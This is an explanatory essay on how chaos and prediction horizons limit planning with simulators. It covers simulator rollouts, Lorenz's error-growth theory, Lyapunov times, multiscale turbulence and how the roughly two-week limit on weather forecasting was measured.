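# How chaos and prediction horizons limit planning by simulation

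## What a prediction horizon is and why planners depend on it

A system's prediction horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast of a particular outcome is no better than one based on the system's long-run statistics. A good weather model can predict whether it will rain in a town tomorrow far more accurately than historical averages can. For a particular day three months away, the model adds nothing, and the best available forecast is how often it rains there at that time of year.

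Some systems have no such limit on any practical timescale. In *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1965) pointed out that people can predict the ocean tides about as accurately several years ahead as several days ahead, because tides are essentially periodic. Weather is mostly not periodic, and it also shows sensitive dependence, the mark of a chaotic system. Two almost identical starting states move apart, at first exponentially on average, so a small error in measuring today's weather becomes a large error in the forecast for some later day.

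Prediction horizons matter to anyone who chooses actions for their consequences, whether a farmer, a ministry or an AI system. Such planners increasingly predict those consequences with a simulator, a model that takes a state and an action and returns what happens next. The model can be built from equations or learned from data.

### Planning with a simulator

The planning loop is simple. In the version that *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) describes, a controller generates many candidate action sequences at random, each H steps long. It runs each sequence through a learned simulator, feeding every predicted state back in as the input for the next step. One simulated future made this way is a rollout. A reward function scores the states and actions along each rollout, and the controller keeps the sequence with the highest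 total:

best plan = the sequence (a_t, …, a_{t+H−1}) that maximises Σ r(ŝ_k, a_k), for k from t to t+H−1

The hat on ŝ marks a predicted state. After the first step, every score depends on a prediction, so an error at step ten affects the plan's total score, and nothing in the loop detects it. Later designs keep this basic structure. The systems covered by the survey *World Models* (2026) run rollouts in a compressed internal representation and score them with a reward predictor and a value function, which estimates the reward still to come after the rollout stops.

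An agent can often try its actions in the real world. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, credits the success of AI agents in games, mathematics and coding to easily obtained feedback. In other fields, trials are slow: training a machine-learning model to see whether a change helped can take days, and validating a scientific idea can take months. Some trials are quick but dangerous, as when an agent learns to use a computer inside somebody's live account. Yang proposes that agents practise mostly in a learned simulator and act in the real world sparingly, to gather data and check results. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) applies the same idea when the agent is deciding what to do. Its agent predicts the observations that its actions would produce, uses them to plan, acts, and then starts the next round from what it actually observes.

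The case for simulated feedback is stronger when consequences take longer to appear. *CEO-Bench* (2026) contrasts tasks in which an agent gets a clear goal and a quick result with long-run strategy, where feedback is noisy and late. Climate policy is an extreme case. *GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning environment built around GCAM, a simulator that couples energy, water, land, climate and the economy. The planner sets a global carbon price seven times, once for each five-year period between 2025 and 2060. A single real-world trial would take 35 years and allow no second attempt. The experiment's comparison of costs and temperatures covers 834 completed runs, or more than 29,000 simulated years.

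All of that is feedback about the simulator. Defects in the same experiment's temperature readout affected the plotted outcomes. Yang also warns of a "sim-to-real" gap, the drop in a policy's performance outside the hand-built simulator where it learned. A planner who can't wait for real results will also have trouble finding errors in the simulated ones.

### Where the horizon falls

A harvest example will help define the remaining terms. A farmer's field of wheat will ripen in August. Cutting it takes three dry days and a hired combine harvester, and rain at the wrong time spoils part of the crop. The farmer's simulator is a weather model combined with a simple rule for how grain dries.

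Every rollout starts from an initial condition, here the state of the atmosphere this morning, which forecasters always know with some error. A single rollout is therefore a poor guide, so forecasters run an ensemble of many rollouts from slightly different starts, and its spread gives an estimate of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, in an ensemble of fifty, forty-eight rollouts are dry for the day after tomorrow and forty are dry for a day next week. For a date six weeks away, the fifty rollouts have the same distribution as the weather on that date over past decades. This long-run distribution is the climatology, the baseline that a forecast must beat. The farmer reaches the prediction horizon when the ensemble has spread out to match the climatology.

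A prediction horizon can also be defined by the user's needs. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines a "predictable time horizon" as the average time over which accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. In the paper's example, if farmers need forecasts that are 80% accurate, and accuracy holds at that level for ten days, then heavy investment in monthly or quarterly forecasts would be worth nothing to agriculture.

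A prediction horizon depends on the quantity being predicted. In 2025, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, 38 million Indian farmers received AI-based forecasts of the start of the rainy season up to four weeks ahead, in time to decide what to plant and when. These forecasts predicted the arrival of a season, a much broader target than the rain on one afternoon. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, likewise allow that large-scale, slowly varying features of the atmosphere can stay predictable for longer than day-to-day weather. A planner who reads about "the horizon of the weather" therefore has to ask which quantity it refers to.

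### Practical and intrinsic predictability

Practical predictability is how far ahead one can predict with today's models and measurements, and intrinsic predictability is how far ahead one could predict if both were nearly perfect. For midlatitude weather, Zhang and colleagues estimate the practical limit at around ten days and the intrinsic limit at about two weeks, though an entry on Encyclopedia.pub questions whether the two-week limit has a firm physical basis.

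Better satellites and models can still close the gap between the two figures, but they cannot help predict the particular outcome past the intrinsic limit. Such a limit can exist even when the underlying laws involve no chance. The equations of fluid flow are deterministic, yet Palmer (2024) writes in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that there seems to be a fixed time beyond which one cannot predict, however small the initial uncertainty.

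Intrinsic predictability can't be observed directly, so researchers usually estimate it with a twin experiment. They start two runs of one model from nearly identical states and time how long the runs take to drift as far apart as two randomly chosen states. The estimate is only as good as the model, as the weather researchers acknowledge. Intrinsic predictability is even harder to estimate for human affairs. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that nobody can know how much of today's error is removable, because nobody knows what data people will one day collect or how powerful their algorithms will become. How hard an outcome is to predict depends on the information available. On this view, poor forecasts of people's lives establish a practical limit but leave the intrinsic limit unknown. That seems right, but it also means that optimists can't say how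 much forecasts could improve.

### Four causes of failed prediction

Lorenz attributed imperfect weather forecasts to one or more of three possible causes: a nondeterministic atmosphere, insufficient observations or inadequate forecasting procedures. Because insufficient observations can be either inaccurate or missing, a planner can usefully separate four causes: true randomness, inaccurate measurements of the starting state, missing data and an imperfect model.

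An imperfect model follows rules that differ from the world's. If the grid of the farmer's weather model is too coarse to represent a thunderstorm, none of the fifty rollouts will include the storm that flattens the wheat, and their agreement will be little evidence that the forecast is right. A better simulator directly addresses this cause of error.

Errors in the starting state spoil a forecast even when the model's rules are exactly right. Lorenz isolated this cause by slightly changing the starting state of a deterministic model, in which runs from identical starts stay identical. Errors of realistic size became intolerable after a few days to a few weeks, depending on the circulation pattern at the time. Better instruments can extend the forecast by reducing the starting error, up to the intrinsic limit. A better simulator also helps somewhat, because forecasters estimate the starting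 state by combining observations with a model. Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of weather and climate*, therefore treats model error as one component of the initial error.

If an outcome is truly random, the present doesn't determine it, and a simulator can at best give the correct odds. Lorenz doubted that randomness contributed much to the bad forecasts of his day. But he noted that anyone who considers the atmosphere deterministic must, awkwardly, consider human behaviour deterministic too, because people affect the atmosphere when they build large artificial lakes and clear forests.

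Data is missing when a cause exists but never enters the simulator. For example, the combine's gearbox may be about to fail, but weather models have no variable for gearboxes. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for such causes by interviewing 40 families from a long-running American study, in which even the best algorithm had predicted teenagers' school grades poorly. One girl had done much better than predicted. When she was young, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, but the survey data did not include the neighbour. Other decisive events, such as the death of a father, happened after the last measurement the algorithms could use, so no survey could have recorded them in time.

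The same researchers write the problem as an equation. Let X stand for everything measured about a person, Y for the outcome, and f(X) for the prediction. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error. The last term is learning error, the distance between the prediction and the true average for those people. A better model can reduce the learning error but not the spread.

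Yan and Rahal object to the word "irreducible" because the spread mixes true randomness with the effects of facts that somebody could have measured. The dispute is partly verbal, since Lundberg and colleagues agree that the spread can fall if one changes the task, for instance by measuring more. But planners cannot tell from the spread, which is a single number, how much of it further measurement would remove. Someone who pays for a better simulator to forecast further ahead is assuming that the model limits the forecast. If the limit comes from errors in the measured starting state, the money would be better spent on instruments, and if it comes from missing data, on finding out what nobody has recorded.

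### The particular outcome and the distribution of outcomes

A forecaster who can no longer predict a particular outcome may still know the distribution from which it will come. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, identified weather with the complete state of the atmosphere at an instant, and climate with the statistics of many such states. Errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is no better than a realistic state picked at random. One can still ask how the whole set of states would change if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, a question that does not directly concern the order in which the states occur.

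Planners often ask questions of this sort. The farmer cannot learn which August days will be dry three years from now, but might learn from a simulator with sound long-run statistics whether an early-ripening variety would have fewer wet harvests than a late one over the next twenty years.

Lorenz warned that the variation within one ensemble is presumably much greater than the difference between the averages of two ensembles, so small samples can easily mislead. If the farmer runs one rollout for each variety, out to a harvest well past the horizon, and picks the variety with the better result, the choice will depend largely on which simulated August happened to be dry. A fair comparison needs many rollouts for each plan. It also needs a simulator whose statistics respond correctly to the change in question, because running more rollouts can't correct an error in that response.

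According to Palmer, an outcome is predictable in theory when the forecast distribution differs sufficiently from climatology. In practice, the difference must be large enough to influence a decision. In Palmer's example, a builder loses an amount L if frost ruins fresh concrete, but has fixed costs C that make it expensive to keep waiting. The builder should lay the concrete when the probability of frost is below C/L.

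The same rule applies to the wheat. If another day of waiting costs the farmer 1,000 pounds in hire charges and rain during the harvest would destroy 5,000 pounds' worth of grain, the farmer should start cutting when the chance of rain is below 20%. If seven of fifty rollouts are wet, the chance is 14% and the farmer starts cutting. For any date past the horizon, the ensemble gives about the climatological chance of rain, whatever this morning's measurements were. If that chance is 30%, the farmer can still use it to budget for wet harvests, but it gives no reason to prefer one August date to another.

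### Fixed plans and plans that respond

How much the prediction horizon limits a plan depends on the plan's form. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. The textbook page *Open-loop control laws* defines such a plan as one that uses no feedback, so one can infer everything that follows from the initial state and the actions. That inference fails past the horizon. For example, a farmer who books a combine in May for 12 August has an open-loop plan.

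A closed-loop policy is a rule that chooses each action after observing the current state, such as "Cut once the grain is dry and the forecast shows three dry days." The companion page *Defining a plan* notes that the advantage of such a policy is that the planner already knows what to do in any future state, even without knowing which one will occur. The farmer's rule works in any August and needs only a three-day forecast.

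Many controllers get the same benefit by planning repeatedly. The controller in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) plans a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, observes the new state and plans again, which keeps the model's errors from accumulating. The Indian monsoon programme similarly sent farmers weekly updates by text message. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* reports that the model correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's northward advance, so farmers could adjust their planting.

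Feedback can lose its advantage inside a simulator. If the simulator always returns the same future for the same start and actions, the planner could have computed every observation beforehand, so the best fixed schedule does as well as the best rule. Feedback is useful because the real future differs from the simulated one. The carbon-price experiments don't settle how much it helps with that difference. Zhang and colleagues gave four systems an equal budget of 24 attempts per random seed, but all four fixed their full schedules in advance. The two systems that chose prices step by step had only five and three attempts.

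Planners cannot always correct a plan later. The farmer can postpone the harvest by a day but cannot change the variety in August, months after sowing it. A power station or a law may commit its makers for decades, well past the point where any rollout resembles the actual future. Beyond that point, a planner might still use a simulator to learn how the distribution of outcomes differs between plans, and which rules for responding work well across many simulated futures, even if none of those futures occurs.

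## The mathematics of error growth

Much of the theory of how errors in an initial condition grow comes from two papers by Lorenz. The 1963 paper explains why small errors become large, and the 1969 paper explains why, in some fluids, reducing the initial error eventually stops lengthening the forecast. The two results lead to very different prediction horizons, though popular accounts merge them under the name "butterfly effect".

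### Lorenz's three equations

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a layer of fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top. If the temperature difference is large enough, the fluid starts to turn over. Lorenz described this motion with three variables:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the speed of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The constants σ and b depend on the fluid and the shape of the rolls it forms, and r increases with the heating. At the usual values (σ = 10, r = 28, b = 8/3), the solution never settles down or repeats. The circulation reverses at irregular intervals, although nothing in the equations is random. A plot of the three variables traces a shape with two wings. This shape is the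 system's attractor, the set of states that the system approaches and then never leaves.

Lorenz also gave an argument that applies far beyond this one system. Suppose a deterministic system stays within bounds and keeps returning very close to states it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, the system would roughly repeat its past after each close return. A system whose history never repeats therefore can't keep small differences small. The argument doesn't cover systems that never come back to their old states and grow harder to predict over time. Lorenz thought it improbable that the atmosphere was such a system, since long-range forecasting would then get harder the longer meteorologists took to master it.

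According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, Lorenz had discovered the effect by accident, when he restarted a program from rounded numbers and got a dramatically different forecast from the one with all six digits. In his 1963 paper, he could not say how far ahead real weather could be predicted. The limit might have been a few days or a few centuries.

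Chaos is consistent with Laplace's claim, quoted at the start of *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the future from complete knowledge of the present. Laplace assumed exact data, but chaos is a problem even when the data are only slightly inexact.

### The logarithmic law

Let δ be the error in the initial condition. While the error remains small, it grows on average as δe^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the formal definition:

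λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ→0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ)

The order of the limits matters in defining λ, the average exponential growth rate of a small error. We first let the initial error shrink toward zero, so that it has room to grow for a very long time, and then average the growth rate over that time. For Lorenz's three equations at the usual parameter values, λ is about 0.9 per unit of model time.

The prediction horizon follows in two lines. If a user can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast lasts until time T, when

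δe^(λT) = Δ

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by λ gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose that errors double every day and that a forecast becomes useless when the error is as large as the quantity being predicted. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so a forecast that starts accurate to one part in a thousand lasts about 10 days. Each extra 10 days requires initial measurements about a thousand times more accurate, so a 40-day forecast would need accuracy to one part in a trillion. Accepting errors ten times as large adds only a little over three days, because Δ is inside the same logarithm.

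The law has two weaknesses. First, λ is an average, so it can be misleading for any one forecast. Palmer illustrates this with small rings of starting states on Lorenz's attractor. A ring that starts in one part of the attractor hardly grows, while one that starts nearly midway between the wings soon spreads over both. Second, the law requires errors to grow exponentially all the way to Δ. Valadão and colleagues stress that this is strictly true only if both δ and Δ are infinitesimal. In a system with a single characteristic scale, such as Lorenz's three equations, it is enough for them to be much smaller than the attractor, but the condition is far harder to meet for turbulent air.

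### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger examined in 2023 how many bounces ahead anyone can predict the path of a ball moving among three discs. He did this work for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The discs, each of radius R, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a gap of at least L between any two. The ball moves at constant speed and bounces off the discs perfectly.

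Suppose the ball's path misses the centre of a disc by a distance b. It then strikes the disc at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, displaced by a tiny distance db, strikes at a slightly different angle, with db = R cos θ dθ. A bounce turns a ball through 2θ, so the two paths leave the disc at an angle of 2dθ to each other. By the next disc they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives

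new error ≥ (2L / (R cos θ)) × old error ≥ (2L/R) × old error

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, becomes 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if one ball hit a disc in the centre, the other would miss it. Atomic precision therefore gives centimetre accuracy for fewer than 12 bounces. The real number would be lower, because the calculation ignores errors in velocity and treats every collision as head-on, the case in which errors grow least.

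Nobody can launch a pinball that accurately. With a more realistic error of a hundredth of a millimetre, the same law gives just under five bounces. Reducing that error by a factor of 100,000, to the size of an atom, would add only about seven more.

Heninger treats atomic precision as a fundamental limit because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes an object's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. This seems wrong for a standard steel pinball, which weighs about 80 grams. If its position is known to within an atom's width, the minimum uncertainty in its velocity is less than 10⁻²³ metres per second, which has no noticeable effect over a few bounces. For a ball moving at one metre per second, the best balance between the two uncertainties is at a position uncertainty near 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. By the logarithmic law, this extra precision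 makes ten more bounces predictable. The quantum limit for this idealised game is thus nearer 22 bounces than 12, though heat and the rough surfaces of real discs would probably limit prediction sooner.

The conclusion still holds after the correction. In a purely classical world, we could keep reducing the initial error and so keep extending the prediction horizon, however slowly. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum initial error, which chaos amplifies, so the horizon has a limit.

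Replacing the classical simulator with a quantum one doesn't help. In Heninger's account, the ball's wave packet (the region where one might find it) widens at the same rate as the classical error, until the ball has some chance of being almost anywhere on the board. Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who objects that quantum systems do not amplify small differences in their starting states as classical ones do. Deutsch is right about the wave function, which obeys a linear equation. But the wave function gives only probabilities for the ball's position, and a player wants to know the one place where an observer will find it.

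### Lyapunov times from milliseconds to millions of years

The Lyapunov time, the inverse of the Lyapunov exponent, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Reducing the initial error tenfold always extends the prediction horizon by about 2.3 Lyapunov times. Horizons still differ greatly between systems because their Lyapunov times do.

| System | Lyapunov time | Gain from a start ten times as accurate |
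|---|---|---|
| Smallest eddies in turbulent air | about 3 milliseconds | about 7 milliseconds |
| Pinball between three discs | 0.6 bounces | 1.4 bounces |
| Weather systems in 1970s global models | 3 to 6 days | 7 to 13 days |
| Inner planets | about 5 million years | about 12 million years |

The weather figures come from error-doubling times of two to four days, which Lorenz reported in 1975 from the large circulation models of the period. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that the inner solar system is also chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about five million years. If astronomers know the Earth's position to within 15 metres, and a forecast becomes worthless when its error is as large as the Earth's distance from the Sun, the logarithmic law gives a horizon of roughly 115 million years. A chaotic system can therefore be predictable enough for planning if its Lyapunov time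 is long compared with the length of the plan.

The figure for turbulent air is much stranger. The physicist David Ruelle argued that the Lyapunov exponent of a turbulent flow is set by its fastest motions, which gives

λ ≈ √Re / T₀

Here T₀ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, roughly how long they take to rotate once. Re is the Reynolds number, which is high when viscosity is too weak to smooth out the flow. In *Chaos and predictability of homogeneous-isotropic turbulence*, Boffetta and Musacchio (2017) confirmed with detailed simulations that the Lyapunov exponent rises with Re, though physicists still debate how fast. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, Valadão and colleagues put Re at about a billion. T₀ is then 100 seconds, and the Lyapunov time is about three milliseconds.

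Tomorrow's weather can be forecast even though some errors grow very quickly. The fastest-growing errors affect only the smallest eddies, and they stop growing once the forecast has those eddies completely wrong. Forecasters don't care about eddies that small, but they do care how long the errors take to spread to a storm.

### Flows with many scales

Lorenz took up this question in 1969. The answer depends on how the flow's energy is divided between large and small eddies. Physicists describe this division with an energy spectrum, E(k) ∝ k⁻ⁿ, where the wavenumber k is higher for smaller eddies. Small eddies have a fair amount of energy when n = 5/3, as in three-dimensional turbulence, but very little when n = 3.

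An error in small eddies disturbs eddies twice their size, then eddies twice as large again, and so on upwards. Each step should take about one turnover time of the eddies involved. As *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) explains, dimensional reasoning gives that time as

τ(k) ∝ k^((n−3)/2)

For n = 5/3, the exponent is −2/3. Each time the eddies halve in size, the step takes only 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, times as long. Counting down from the largest eddies, and measuring in their turnover time, the total time for an error to climb from the bottom to the top is

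1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

The sum stays finite even if the error begins in infinitely small eddies. Ten steps, which cover a thousandfold range of sizes, provide 99% of it. Measuring eddies smaller than a thousandth of the size of the largest ones therefore gains almost nothing.

| Slope of the spectrum | Time for each step, relative to the step above it | Total, in turnover times of the largest eddies |
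|---|---|---|
| −5/3 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| −7/3 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| −3 | 1 | unlimited |
| Steeper than −3 | more than 1 | unlimited |

If the energy spectrum has a slope of −3, errors take equally long to spread from any scale to one twice as large. Each halving of the smallest measured scale therefore extends the prediction horizon by the same amount, and the horizon has no upper limit. With a steeper slope, each halving adds more time than the last.

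Palmer puts the argument in terms of computers. Suppose a weather model makes good forecasts for seven days, and its operators halve the size of its grid boxes. If errors grow twice as fast at each smaller scale, the first halving extends the forecast by three and a half days and the second by less than two. Further halvings never extend it past 14 days. These figures are illustrative; the next section covers the measured limit.

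The same result can be written in terms of the size of the error. Valadão and colleagues use a finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast an error of a given size grows, averaged over many trials. For errors larger than the velocity of the smallest eddies, they find that the growth rate falls with the square of the error. Adding up the time spent at each size replaces the logarithmic law with

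T ≈ T₀ (Δ² − δ²) / U²

where U is the typical velocity of the largest eddies. For a user who tolerates errors up to U, an initial error of 10% of U gives a horizon of 0.99 T₀. Cutting the error to 1% gives 0.9999 T₀. (This horizon is about one turnover time and the series gives 2.7 because rough scaling arguments of this kind don't fix the constant in front.) Under the logarithmic law, the same improvement would have bought 2.3 Lyapunov times, as it always does.

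In principle, a forecaster could extend the prediction horizon by measuring even the smallest eddies almost perfectly, because the logarithmic law applies again at that scale. But Valadão and colleagues show that the required accuracy is unrealistic and that the random motion of molecules soon interferes. They tested this on a shell model, a simplified set of equations with one variable for each size of eddy. Two runs started from exactly the same state and differed only in their thermal noise. The noise produced errors that first grew exponentially and then spread to larger scales as any other error would. At high Reynolds numbers, their formulas give a total time for this growth of about one turnover of the largest eddies. Because a shell model doesn't represent location, these results are evidence about how errors spread across scales, not about the predictability of any particular storm.

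Lorenz's 1969 calculation was more elaborate than the sum above. He tracked the energy of the error at each scale in a statistical model and noted when each scale became saturated, meaning that the forecast there was as bad as it could get. The gaps between these saturation times shrank by a constant ratio, which gave the convergent series. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, describe the main objection to this model, which is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with a −5/3 spectrum. Large-scale stirring of a two-dimensional flow normally produces a slope of −3. According to Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, Rotunno and Snyder's results largely answer the objection, because the slope matters much more than the type of equation.

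A simulator that doesn't resolve small eddies also leaves out their fast-growing errors, so a twin experiment in it can give a longer prediction horizon than the real system has. Leung and colleagues note that until recently global weather models resolved only the large scales, where the atmosphere's spectrum has a slope of about −3, and not the smaller scales, where it flattens to −5/3.

### What is proved and what is not

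In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue that Lorenz's phrase referred to the finite limit on prediction in his 1969 work, not to the sensitive dependence in his 1963 work. The two differ in whether forecasts depend continuously on the initial conditions. In the three-equation system of 1963, the forecast for any given date approaches the truth as the initial error approaches zero, so a small enough error makes an accurate forecast possible in principle. With the finite limit, this continuity fails beyond a certain lead time. Forecasts then don't converge on what actually happens as the initial error shrinks, and only an error of exactly zero would give an accurate forecast.

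Does any real fluid behave this way? The standard description of a fluid is the Navier–Stokes equations. For flow in two dimensions, mathematicians have proved that the solution depends continuously on the start. Leung and colleagues write the result as

error at time t ≤ L(T) × initial error, for all t up to T

L(T) is finite, however large, so a small enough initial error keeps the forecast good until T. A two-dimensional fluid can therefore be predicted arbitrarily far ahead, whatever its spectrum. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether continuity holds in three dimensions, and linked the question to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. For fluids with no viscosity, mathematicians have found examples in which one initial state leads to several different futures, but have not proved that this happens in general.

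The two-dimensional theorem seems to contradict Lorenz, whose model was also two-dimensional. Leung and colleagues reconcile them by looking at L(T), which grows exponentially as a model resolves smaller eddies when the slope is shallower than −3. It stops growing only at the scale where viscosity smooths out the flow, and weather models fall short of that scale by at least seven or eight orders of magnitude. The theorem therefore guarantees a good forecast only if the initial error is smaller than anyone will ever achieve.

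Palmer, Döring and Seregin similarly conclude that the barrier exists in the real atmosphere "in an asymptotic sense", for initial errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scale at which viscosity takes over. They add that the effect comes and goes, and that ensembles can give warning of it. This is good evidence for a practical barrier, but not a mathematical proof. Zhang and colleagues concede that the relationship between the turbulence models and the real atmosphere is still unclear, although most researchers accept that a limit very likely exists.

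Whether the horizon is finite at a slope of exactly −3 is still disputed. Lorenz inferred from the two shallower slopes that it would be unlimited, but he never ran that case. When Leung and colleagues ran it, the steps still shortened slightly towards smaller scales, which implies a finite horizon. The effect was marginal in Lorenz's model and clearer in five pairs of direct simulations. They could not explain the disagreement.

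Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules damps out such a small disturbance. Palmer (2024), in a reply under the same title, calls their model plausible but heuristic. In the shell model of Valadão and colleagues, a disturbance at such small scales first shrinks, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and only later grows. By then it may be indistinguishable from thermal noise. The butterfly may therefore not matter, but the thermal noise still limits the forecast.

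Durran and Gingrich (2014) compared a modified version of Lorenz's model with ensemble forecasts of two winter storms, in which the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that errors in the large-scale pattern, which can still be reduced, may often be the limiting factor in today's forecasts, rather than errors in the smallest eddies.

### What stays predictable

Past the prediction horizon, the attractor still describes a chaotic system's long-run behaviour. Nobody can predict which way Lorenz's fluid will be circulating at a distant moment, but over a long run it must circulate each way half the time, because the three equations stay the same if X and Y both change sign. Lorenz observed in 1963 that the statistics of turbulence are often regular even when its details are not. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, make the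 same point about relatively simple chaotic systems, and add that typical behaviour is easy to generate by sampling from the long-run distribution.

One can also predict how the statistics respond to a changed condition. Reducing the heating in Lorenz's equations from r = 28 to r = 10 eliminates the chaos, and the fluid settles into a steady circulation. Anyone with the equations can work this out, even if they cannot predict a single reversal at r = 28. Lorenz's question about doubled carbon dioxide has the same form, although answering it requires extensive computation with a climate model.

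Slow variables offer a third route, which Lorenz explored in 1975. The temperature of the sea surface changes more slowly than the weather above it. If warm and cool seas go with different distributions of weather, a forecaster can beat climatology by using the distribution that matches the sea, for as long as the sea temperature stays predictable. Often it's enough to assume that the sea temperature won't change. Ice cover is an extreme case. A forecast that the next ice age will not begin within a century is almost certainly correct.

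Such forecasts depend on how slowly large errors approach their maximum. The mathematics of small errors is of little help here, because the processes that limit large errors may have nothing to do with those that make small errors grow. Lorenz therefore thought that climate might not have a single limit of predictability. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. Averaging can't remove the limit altogether, because the average of a series that never repeats doesn't repeat either.

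Slow variables also make long-run statistics harder to estimate. If the next decade is predictable because the ocean is unusually warm, that decade is a poor sample of the long-run climate. To find a policy's effect on long-run statistics, a planner must then run the simulator well past that decade, until the influence of today's ocean has faded. Lorenz concluded more generally that the more predictable a climate's own course is, the harder it is to predict its response to a change.

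### When the statistics fail too

At r = 10, Lorenz's fluid can settle into either of two steady circulations, clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on its starting state. Similarly, some chaotic systems are multistable, meaning that each has two or more possible sets of long-run statistics and the starting state determines which set applies. Lorenz called such systems intransitive and pointed to laboratory experiments with rotating, heated pans of water, some of which behave this way. If the present state is close to the boundary between two regimes, a small measurement error can lead a simulation to predict the wrong long-run statistics as well as the wrong particular outcome.

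A system is more troublesome if it stays in one regime for a very long time and then moves to another without an outside push. Lorenz writes that some scientists have conjectured that the Earth's climate does this when it passes between glacial and interglacial periods. While one regime lasts, its statistics are an excellent guide to the future, but they may give no sign that another regime exists. Heninger and Johnson call chaos non-stationary when the distribution itself changes unpredictably over time. A forecaster then can't reliably know the odds or produce a typical example of future behaviour by sampling from past behaviour. Some regularities, such as the energy spectra of fluids, may still persist.

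These cases are hard to recognise from data. Lorenz warned that researchers studying the effect of sea temperature could mistake a spontaneous change of regime for that effect, or miss a real effect that a spontaneous change had cancelled. Such cases are also hard to identify by simulation. In a very simple climate model, changing one uncertain constant can turn a single climate into two, while a detailed model may need impractically long runs.

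Rollouts that start from today's state can therefore give nearly the same long-run odds and all be wrong, because they have all stayed in the same regime. A planner can test for this by starting some rollouts from very different states and checking whether their statistics converge. If they don't, the simulator has more than one set of long-run statistics, and the planner needs other evidence to tell whether the real world does too.

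## How the two-week limit of weather forecasting was measured

Lorenz's theory implies that the atmosphere may have a finite prediction horizon, but scaling arguments can't determine its length in days. Meteorologists measure practical predictability by scoring real forecasts and estimate intrinsic predictability with twin experiments.

### Scoring real forecasts

The usual score is the anomaly correlation. Forecasters take a map of the 500-hPa height, the altitude at which air pressure falls to about half its sea-level value. The hills and valleys on this map trace the large highs and lows that steer storms. At each point they subtract the climatological average for the date, so that a forecast earns no credit for making January colder than July. They then correlate the forecast anomalies f with the anomalies a that actually occurred:

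anomaly correlation = Σ f·a / √(Σ f² × Σ a²)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and realistic weather maps picked at random average 0. In practice, as Zhang and colleagues explain, meteorologists usually count a forecast of large weather systems as useful down to a score of 0.6. The threshold is a convention, but some algebra shows why it is sensible. If forecast and actual anomalies both have variance σ², a forecast with correlation ρ has a mean squared error of

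error = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Always predicting the climatological average gives a mean squared error of σ², the variance of the weather. The forecast does better only if ρ, its correlation with the actual weather, is above 0.5. At 0.6 its mean squared error is 20% lower than that of the average, and at zero it is 2σ². A single forecast past the horizon is therefore worse than the average, because it predicts specific storms in the wrong places.

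By the 0.6 standard, the best forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) were useful for about 7 days in the late 1980s and about 10 days by 2018, a gain of one day per decade. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere improved more, because satellites filled the gaps in its sparse network of weather stations. Zhang and colleagues report that five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks had a smaller average error in 2016 than two-day forecasts had in 1990.

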